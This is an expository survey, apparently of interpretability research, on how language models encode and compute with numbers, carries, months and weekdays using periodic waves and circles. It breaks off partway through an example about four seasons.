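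A separate probe for each digit mapped the model's vector to a point on a circle with ten places. On numbers not used to fit them, the probes recovered every digit 91 per cent of the time for Llama-3-8B and 92 per cent for Mistral-7B. Accuracy was below 20 per cent in most other bases, and a probe using a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1 per cent of the time. Mistral receives one digit per token, but Llama receives each number up to 999 as a single token, so its input does not separate the digits.

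Levy and Geva found the digits harder to change than to read. They rotated the point representing one digit by half a circle, which should change 375 to 325, and asked the model to add zero. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance, and its answer was at least close in about half of all cases. This shows that the model uses the digit code, but it probably also has other sources for the number.

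The circle for the last digit is the helix's circle of period 10. The helix's circle of period 100 differs slightly from a code for the tens digit. It places 27 at 27 hundredths of a turn, whereas a code for the tens digit alone would put all the numbers from 20 to 29 at the same point. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted GPT-J's circle without the numbers ending in 3 and found that 93 fell between 89 and 95, which favours the helix's circle. But the two codes always differ by less than a tenth of a turn, so a probe for one would do fairly well on the other.

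In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that process individual digits during addition. They identified neurons that responded similarly when the sums in one column matched, as in 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units column. They then copied the activity of one column's neurons from one sum to another. For example, copying the units neurons' activity from 261 + 512 into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama-3-8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama-3-70B, at 15 to 33.5 per cent. None of the sums involved carrying, so each column could be added independently.

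Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Baeumel and colleagues' summary of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other works out the last digit. For 27 + 35, an estimate anywhere from 58 to 66 and a last digit of 2 are enough to give 62. This split is similar to Zhou and colleagues' division between long and short waves. It is also compatible with the helix, which contains both kinds of information, but it doesn't show whether the last digit comes from adding angles or from a memorised table of digit sums.

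### The same waves in other models

Different models encode numbers in similar ways, despite the disagreement about algorithms. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models for numbers, but not for randomly chosen pieces of words.

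They also built a probe that had to read numbers through sine waves, and applied it to numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most layers of six models, it identified more than 90 per cent of numbers it had not seen in training. A probe trained on one layer of a small Llama model usually worked on the others, except the first and last. Probes trained only on bare sums did much worse on ordinary sentences. This is a reason for caution about the other studies here, nearly all of which used bare sums.

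*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B departs from the wave pattern, so the pattern is not universal. The same paper traces some arithmetic mistakes to number embeddings that fit the waves poorly. Moving those embeddings closer to the model's own pattern improved accuracy, which is further evidence that models use the waves to do arithmetic.

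### Carries in long sums

When the answer fits in one token, the model can produce it all at once. It has to write longer answers from left to right, so it must compute the carry from the columns on the right before writing them. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The tens and units together are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The whole part, 1, is the carry, so the first digit of the answer, 651, is 5 + 1 = 6.

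Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate this value, 1.51, with some noise and then round it down. If Φ is the true value, δ its fractional part and σ the size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds x. They tested this on Qwen3-4B, which receives one digit per token, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common when Φ was near a whole number and rare in between. The best fit had σ of about 0.05 and explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. With that much noise, the formula gives a 34 per cent chance of error at Φ = 0.98, about 2 per cent at 0.90 and practically none at 0.5.

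Wen and colleagues used probes on the last layer to trace the model's errors to the carry. The model got 86 per cent of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96 per cent when they combined a probe's column sum with the true carry, but only to 90.5 per cent when they combined the true column sum with a probe's carry. They also pushed the model's vectors from the cluster for one digit towards the cluster for the next, and the answer changed after a smaller push when the carry was borderline. This second test is less informative because, in the last layer, a push towards the cluster for 5 should make the model output 5 however it worked out the carry.

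Much larger models make the same kind of mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two types of error made up 87.9 per cent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One type is a wrong carry when a column adds up to 9 or 10, which in Wen and colleagues' terms means that Φ is within 0.1 of a whole number. These errors occurred largely independently of one another, as expected if random noise affected each column.

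In the other type of error, the model misaligns the two numbers, as if one had extra zeros at the end. This has no obvious connection to waves. GPT-5, which receives digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Most of Claude's errors involved carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mainly misaligned the numbers.

### Multiplication

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested whether noise around carries also explains mistakes in multiplication, using 16,991 problems and five small models, and found that it doesn't. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula predicted error rates less accurately than assuming the average error rate for every problem would. Multiplication adds up several partial products, so carries can be as large as 17, compared with at most 2 in a sum of three numbers.

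When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one in 92.7 per cent of 3,542 cases, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. A separate wave of period 2 would explain this. Odd and even numbers are half a turn apart on a circle of period 2, while neighbouring digits are only a tenth of a turn apart on the circle of period 10, so noise should change the digit more easily than its parity. In the two highest columns, however, most errors were off by one.

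Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internal vectors, so this explanation is still a guess. Two other Qwen models kept parity in 68 to 70 per cent of tens-digit errors, but Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B did so no more often than chance. Those two also got only 25 and 29 per cent of products right, compared with 56 per cent for Qwen3.5-2B, so their errors may have been too close to guesses to show any pattern. A wave of period 2 can't be the whole explanation, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found one in a Llama model too.

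## Where the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from

Studies of numbers in language models keep finding waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. To find out why, Fu and colleagues checked whether the same periods appear outside transformers. They took the Fourier transform of the number embeddings of nine language models, four of which have non-transformer designs (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear), and of GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a vector based on the words near it. All of them had peaks at the three periods. So did the counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, which involve no neural network.

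### Round numbers in text

People use round numbers more often than other numbers of similar size. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, confirmed this for 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts and speech. One reason is that a round number can stand for a range. A speaker can say that 100 people came when 103 did, but not that 103 came when 100 did. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as the inverse square of the number. After allowing for this, the logarithm of the frequency in English was higher by 1.13 for multiples of 10, another 0.40 for multiples of 5, and only 0.13 for multiples of 3 and 0.12 for multiples of 2. Divisibility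 by 7 made no difference.

A surplus of multiples of 10 is enough to produce the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A sequence with high values at every tenth position and low values elsewhere contains equally strong waves of periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Extra multiples of 5 strengthen the waves of periods 5 and 2.5, and Zhou and colleagues did find a peak at period 2.5 in GPT-2-XL's embeddings. A peak at period 2 is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to tell odd numbers from even ones.

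How often a number occurs can easily influence its embedding. Fu and colleagues' own models use one table of vectors both as embeddings and as output weights. If 50 is more common than 51 in most contexts, a model can make 50 more probable by shifting its vector in a fixed direction, and the table then encodes how often each number occurs. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also describes number embeddings as mainly reflecting these counts.

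Fu and colleagues call the shared peaks spectral convergence. They use the term geometric convergence only for models that represent numbers so that a linear probe can recover their remainders, such as the last digit.

### Scatter between and within classes

Suppose we sort the numbers from 0 to 999 into ten classes by last digit. A linear probe can tell the classes apart if their averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. Take N numbers in T classes of equal size, and let $e(n)$ be the embedding of n. Let $b_r$ be the average embedding in class r minus the average of all N embeddings, and let $w_n$ be $e(n)$ minus the average of n's own class. The between-class and within-class scatter are

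$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_r b_r b_r^\top,\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_n w_n w_n^\top$$

Both are matrices, because embeddings can spread more in some directions than in others. The trace of each matrix is the total variance of that kind.

The between-class variance follows directly from the spectrum. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power of all the waves that complete a whole number of cycles every T steps, leaving out frequency 0 and dividing squared strengths by N. Each of these waves has the same height at every member of a class, so its strength depends only on the class averages. Fu and colleagues show that this gives

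$$\mathrm{tr}(S_B)=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

The power at the remaining frequencies, again divided by N, gives the within-class variance.

Their theorem shows that if $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class averages coincide, and a linear probe fitted to the embeddings does no better than guessing. It also shows that $\Phi_T$ can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe barely beats guessing.

The simplest example places each number from 0 to 99 on a line at its own value, so that e(n) = n. The averages of the ten last-digit classes are the whole numbers from 45 to 54, and their variance is 8.25. The total power at period 10 and its harmonics is therefore 100 × 8.25 = 825. The variance within a class, such as 7, 17, ..., 97, is also 825, a hundred times the variance between classes. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so it gets at most 19 of the 100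 numbers right, compared with 10 from guessing. It can reach 19, for example, by giving each of the numbers 0 to 8 its own stretch and answering 9 for the rest.

This example fits the theorem, but its spectrum has no peak, so it doesn't show that a visible peak can mislead. A straight line has some power at every frequency, and the power declines smoothly as frequency rises. At period 10 the power is 262, between 321 and 218 at the neighbouring frequencies.

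Fu and colleagues also give an example with a real peak. They place each number from 0 to 999 at 5 times its last digit plus 31 times the number formed by its other digits, so 47 lands at 35 + 124 = 159. The power at period 10 is then about 2.6 times that of the neighbouring frequencies, yet a linear probe gets only about 11 per cent of last digits right. Changing the 31 to 0.03 leaves $\Phi_{10}$ unchanged, but the ten classes then form separate clusters and a probe can get every digit right.

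Real embeddings have many directions, and a probe can use whichever separates the classes best. Let λ be the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, s the within-class variance in the direction where it is smallest, and c the number of times larger it is in the direction where it is largest. Then

$$\frac{1}{(T-1)\,c}\cdot\frac{\Phi_T}{N s}\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac{\Phi_T}{N s}$$

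If c is large, the same spectrum is compatible with very different values of λ. In one of Fu and colleagues' models, c was 8,569, so the two limits for last digits differ by a factor of about 77,000.

### Training on altered text

That model was an LSTM, a recurrent design that was common before transformers. Fu and colleagues trained it and several others from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Most of the models had around 300 million parameters (adjustable weights), and each number from 0 to 999 was a single token. They scored linear probes on numbers left out of the fitting, with Cohen's kappa:

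$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the transformer scored 85.4 for last digits, which corresponds to 87 per cent accuracy. The LSTM scored close to 0, although it had more power at period 10 than the transformer did.

To find out what the transformer learned from, they changed the text or limited how much of it the model could see at once:

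| Training condition | Score for last digits |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
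| Every number redrawn at random | chance |

The peaks were nearly the same in every condition, including the one in the last row, where the random draws kept each number as common as before but removed every other regularity in its use. How common each number is must therefore be enough to produce the peaks. Learning last digits also requires information about which words and numbers occur together.

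Words and other numbers both contribute. When the transformer could see only one number at a time, it could learn only from the surrounding words, and it still reached 45.0. Swapping the numbers kept realistic runs of numbers but put them among the wrong words, and the transformer then reached 28.8. Fu and colleagues did not identify which words matter. Words that usually come before round numbers, such as "nearly" in "nearly 100", are plausible candidates, but they could hardly help distinguish 3 from 7.

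With the original text, the transformer scored 96.1 for odd and even, 63.5 for remainders mod 5 and 34.9 for mod 4, but close to 0 for mod 3, 7 and 9. Mod 5 is harder than the last digit, even though the last digit determines it. One likely reason is that a probe for mod 5 has to give 3 and 8 the same answer, although they lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 10.

Both the peaks and the probe scores grew gradually during training, without the sudden jump of grokking.

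### Network design and optimizer

Fu and colleagues also compared three designs under two optimizers, the rules that determine how training changes the weights. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent designs. The scores are again for last digits:

| Design | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Neither optimizer was always better, and the peaks hardly changed. Two classical word-vector methods, PPMI and word2vec, scored 27.1 and 29.3 on the same text.

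The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the frequency list, which suggests that its embeddings contained little else about numbers. It had fewer parameters than the others, 232 million, but size was probably not the problem, since cutting it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, raised its scores to 85 for odd and even and 39 for last digits, and c fell from 8,569 to 1,048. So a recurrent design did not in itself prevent the model from learning a readable code.

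In published language models, peaks and readable remainders occur together much more reliably. Fu and colleagues probed eight of these models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all eight scored above 98 for mod 2, 5 and 10. Scores for remainders unrelated to the decimal system varied more. For mod 3, GPT-2 was at chance and Llama-3-8B scored 99.8. For mod 7, Llama-3-8B was at chance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4. Nikankin and colleagues had listed neurons in Llama-3-8B that respond to remainders mod 3 and mod 7. If the mod 7 neurons are real, the model probably has to compute those remainders in later layers, since a linear probe can't read them from its embeddings.

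### Learning from sums alone

A model can also learn the code without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random starting weights on nothing but additions of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. Take 123,700 + 456,500 = 580,200. The last token of the answer is 200, which is (700 + 500) mod 1000. The token before it is 123 + 456 plus a carry of 1. In general, each token of the answer is

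$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. Ordinary addition therefore contains a modular addition for every token, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1000. The models developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect probe scores for all three, with either optimizer.

When all the numbers and answers were below 1000, each fitted into one token and no answer wrapped around. The embeddings then varied with the optimizer and the random initialization, and probe scores stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to get unseen sums right and another never did. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL developed no short-period waves when they trained it from scratch on sums that fitted into single tokens. The nine-digit result shows that ordinary text is not the only source of the waves.

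Nine-digit sums differ from three-digit sums in more than how they are tokenized, so Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The model with three digits per token learned the peaks and the remainders. The model with most six-digit numbers as single tokens learned neither. This supports the wrap-around explanation but not conclusively, because the second tokenizer also needs far more number tokens, and each one appears less often in training.

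Real language models differ in the same way. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A model with one token per digit has no embedding for 347, so it has to build any representation of the whole number in later layers. Levy and Geva found circular representations of decimal digits in the later layers of one such model, Mistral-7B.

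The periods also change with the number base. When Fu and colleagues wrote six-digit sums in base 15 instead of base 10, the models learned remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 instead of mod 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition mod 10 splits into addition mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into mod 3 and mod 5, but addition mod 16 does not split into smaller moduli with no common factor.

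That explanation fits bases 10 and 15 better than base 16. Addition mod 113 can't be split either, yet Nanda and colleagues' network learned it with waves. A wave of period 2 should also have been useful in base 16, because the parity of a sum's last digit depends only on the parity of the two numbers' last digits.

### How far the criticism of earlier work reaches

Fu and colleagues argue that a spectrum is unreliable evidence that a network has learned modular structure, and they cite Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues among those who relied on one. Fu's LSTM justifies the warning, but both earlier groups also removed waves from their networks, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the waves should have done little harm if they were only a by-product of how often numbers occur. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments with the helix provide the same kind of evidence.

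Zhou and colleagues' other main experiment, in which number embeddings from a text-trained model enabled GPT-2-small to learn addition, is more open to the criticism. It shows that the embeddings contain something useful, but not that the waves are what makes them useful.

Fu and colleagues' main measure, the linear probe, shows what a later layer could read from the embeddings, but not whether it does. They came closest to testing whether models use this information when they trained two of their models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained with randomly redrawn numbers. But redrawing the numbers also removed everything else a model can learn about them from text, including their size, so the readable last digits may not explain the faster learning.

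The criticism applies most directly to claims that matching spectra show a shared code. Štefánik and colleagues found the same 63 strongest frequencies in eight models, but numbers may appear at similar rates in the models' training text, which could explain at least part of the match. Their probe is better evidence because it identified numbers it had not seen in training, which would require more than a record of how common each number is.

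Periodic outputs need similar caution. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that small networks that generalised on modular addition had more periodic logits for the correct answer, but treats this only as a consistency check. The correct answers repeat, so any network that gets them right will have periodic outputs almost by definition. The mod-113 result was informative because the network relied almost entirely on five of the 56 possible frequencies, and correct answers do not require so few.

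A model can also add well without clear waves in its embeddings. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings only faintly resemble the usual pattern, got 0.05 per cent of sums of two numbers below 500 wrong. Of the eight models tested, only Phi 4 made fewer errors. OLMo 2 32B's training data presumably had the same surplus of round numbers as the other models' data, so this surplus does not guarantee a strong wave pattern. The model might form waves in its later layers, which the study did not examine.

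## Months and weekdays: circles in the representation, ordinary addition in the computation

Months and weekdays repeat, so a circle suits them better than it suits numbers. Llama-3.1-8B represents the twelve months around a circle, but the evidence indicates that it uses ordinary addition to calculate with them. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway around the circle.

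### A search for two-dimensional features

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a language model stores each concept as a single direction, and its internal vectors are sums of a few such directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenged the claim that one direction is always enough to represent a concept.

A concept that takes up several dimensions can sometimes be split into simpler parts. A model could store latitude and longitude separately, because knowing one reveals little about the other. It could also give each dog breed its own direction, with only one in use at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways. If the coordinates a and b are independent, then $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Points on a circle don't satisfy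 this equation, since a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. Real features fall somewhere in between, so for each candidate the researchers measured the smallest statistical dependence between its coordinates under any rotation, and the largest share of its points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line.

They found candidates with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many directions that point to different parts of it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped directions that lay at small angles to each other, rebuilt the vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2-small, the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th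 and 15th on the combined measures. In Mistral-7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 groups and found the weekdays and months again, but no other clear case. (The next section explains how word statistics can produce such circles.)

### Swapping one weekday for another

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral-7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama-3-8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has these circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

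The researchers also changed the starting day inside the two larger models. They took the vector at the word "Monday", projected it onto the top five PCA directions, and fitted a map from these to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced. They then moved the point to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. The averaging removes any other record of the day, so a change in the answer must come from the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire vector from a prompt with the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral-7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

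The autoencoder's circle, found without these prompts, worked nearly as well at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. It put the new answer's logit 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. At layer 6, the circle fitted at layer 8 no longer worked, but the autoencoder's circle still gave a lead of 2.32. This makes it unlikely that the circle is an artefact of fitting.

These results are good evidence against the view that every feature is a single direction, because the models extract the day from a plane. They don't contradict the other part of the hypothesis, that a vector is a sum of a few features, since some of those features can be two-dimensional.

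Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Monday slightly towards Sunday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found evidence against this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the weekday's vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

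Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is easier to reconcile with the one-direction view, because each day could have its own direction within a shared plane. But evenly spaced neighbours would be only 51 degrees apart, so a neuron that reads Monday's direction would also pick up 62 per cent of Tuesday's signal. These directions overlap far more than the nearly independent ones the hypothesis usually assumes.

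Swapping the starting day does not reveal how a model adds, because the answer would change in the same way whether the model turned the circle, converted the day to a number, or looked up the answer in a memorised table. Engels and colleagues found a hint about the method at layer 25 of Mistral-7B. After they subtracted what the starting day and the number of days each explained separately, the answers lay on a clear circle. They suggested that the model might use the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

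### Six months after August as 14

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the step at which Llama-3.1-8B adds, using questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as ordinary sums. With intervals of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but right only 55 per cent of the time when the count passed December. This suggests that the model does not add by rotating around a circle, because passing December should then make no difference.

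However, this clue depends on the prompt. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave the same model Engels and colleagues' month questions, counted only month names as possible answers, and measured 95 per cent accuracy. Since 78 of those 144 questions pass December, the model must have got at least nine in ten of them right. On Feucht and colleagues' version, with intervals of up to 12 months, the share was about two thirds.

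The interventions are stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues used training to find a small set of directions, eight for months, that they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. For example, copying the number of months from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to October. At the last token, just before the neurons of layer 18, they could swap the starting month with 93 per cent success and the number of months with 98 per cent. Just after those neurons, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the answer with 85 per cent success. The neurons of layer 18 therefore do much of the combining. Yet the answers did not reliably form a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

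Feucht and colleagues then copied answers between tasks. Copying the answer directions from "6+8=" into a month question made the model output February, and such copies worked about as often as the model normally gets month questions right. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14. Over 60 per cent of these month-to-sum copies gave either the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 114. The extra 100 may appear because month questions never need a hundreds digit. The researchers had fitted the directions separately for each task, so the fitting alone is unlikely to explain why copying between tasks worked.

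Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but when Feucht and colleagues copied them from month questions into an addition prompt, the model output different numbers. A model that had only rotated a circle of twelve could not have done this, because 3 and 15 are the same point on that circle. For questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

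### The neurons that add

The sums in calendar questions have periods also found in ordinary arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition prompts to read waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the probes for the shorter periods also found circles in the calendar questions. They then used the probes to change the sum. For "four months after March", changing 7 to 6 should turn July into June. Averaged over prompts, the model's answers moved to the intended months, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold. Results varied between individual prompts, and the method largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, the company behind much of the research, calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* because of the enlargement.

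Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, wrote strongly to the answer directions for addition. Sixteen of them did so for months and 15 for weekdays. The table gives the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer, with intervals limited to one cycle for the calendar and clock questions:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
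|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The same neurons matter for all four tasks. Without them, accuracy stayed well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

Each neuron in this model computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a fixed curve, and multiplies the two results. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depended mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. Such neurons can directly supply the products that the Clock algorithm needs. Each of the 28 responds with one period and writes to the circle with that period. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow pointing towards the answer. When the problem was four hours after 18:00, the arrows pointed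 roughly to 22 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours. Kantamneni and Tegmark had been unable to isolate how neurons combine two numbers. These measurements supply part of that missing step, but they do not establish that the neurons follow the angle-sum identities exactly.

The account is weaker for weekdays. Swaps between weekday questions and sums worked best when Monday counted as 5, but using the probes to change the sum worked best when Monday counted as 2 (with Saturday as 0). Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

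### Whether the two studies conflict

The experiments are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word for the starting day or month, before attention had copied it to the last token. Feucht and colleagues found the same kind of circle at that word in Llama-3.1-8B. Later layers could convert August's position on the circle into an 8, in which case the circle would encode the input but play no part in the addition.

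Haim and McNamee's results fit this order of events. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, changing the starting month affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Moving the last token's vector towards another answer worked mainly in the last third.

The circle of answers in the late layers also affects the model's output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a closed curve through the seven weekday answers at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the vector along the curve made the output pass through the days in order, whereas moving it in a straight line made the output jump between non-adjacent days. Gupta and colleagues point out that changes so close to the output translate almost directly into logits. When they moved a weekday around its circle at layer 2, the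 model's behaviour changed in steps.

| Study | Model | Layers | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Up to about 15–17 | The starting day or month on its circle |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Around 18 | The sum, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | The answer's place on a closed curve |

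The disagreement is over Engels and colleagues' suggestion that the model adds on the circle of days or months. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is against it. The circle of answers that Engels and colleagues saw at layer 25 of Mistral-7B may also appear only after the addition, but Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and Mistral-7B may work differently. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports a similar late effect in SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers. Edits that respected the weekly cycle could change its answers only at layer 22 or later, and the paper describes these edits as a partial summary of what the model does and "not the model's own mechanism".

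### What would count as computing with a circle

Finding a circle does not establish what it does in a computation, as *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) also stresses. Swapping points on the circle adds evidence that later layers use it, but those layers could simply be converting it into a different representation.

To show that a model computes with a circle, researchers have to find where the model turns the inputs into the answer and intervene there. Their changes should shift the answer by the amount expected under the proposed operation, even when a rival operation would give a different result, as with the sums 3 and 15. They should also identify the parts of the model that carry out the operation and show that removing them damages it. The evidence for number circles in Llama-3.1-8B comes close to this standard for months, but its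 weakest point is that the circles had to be enlarged tenfold.

The circle of months does not meet the standard for addition, but the model could still use it in the next step, when it converts a sum such as 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model does this. If later layers wrap the sum around a circle of twelve, the model would be using the month circle to find the remainder after adding.

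## Predicting circles and spheres from word statistics

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays and months in circles but answers calendar questions little better than chance, so calendar arithmetic is an unlikely reason for the circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to word statistics in the text. Months that are close in the year tend to appear near each other in writing, and the strength of this tendency depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The researchers derive both the circle and its finer bends from this one regularity.

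Their theory is about classical word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from which words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and $P_i$ the overall share of word i. The matrix

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

compares how often two words occur together with what chance would produce. An entry is 0 at chance level, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that, and never more than 2. How common each word is cancels out. The circle of months therefore has a different source from the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in number embeddings, which Fu and colleagues could reproduce from the frequency of each number alone.

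An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of values, one per word, that the matrix scales by a single number, the eigenvalue. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec's vectors approximate the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate in each direction is its value in one eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the arrangement of the months depends only on the months' own part of the matrix, so finding that part's eigenvectors is enough to predict the shape.

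### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose that the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

To apply it to a pattern, multiply each row by the pattern, entry by entry, and add up the products:

| Pattern | Result | Eigenvalue |
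|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

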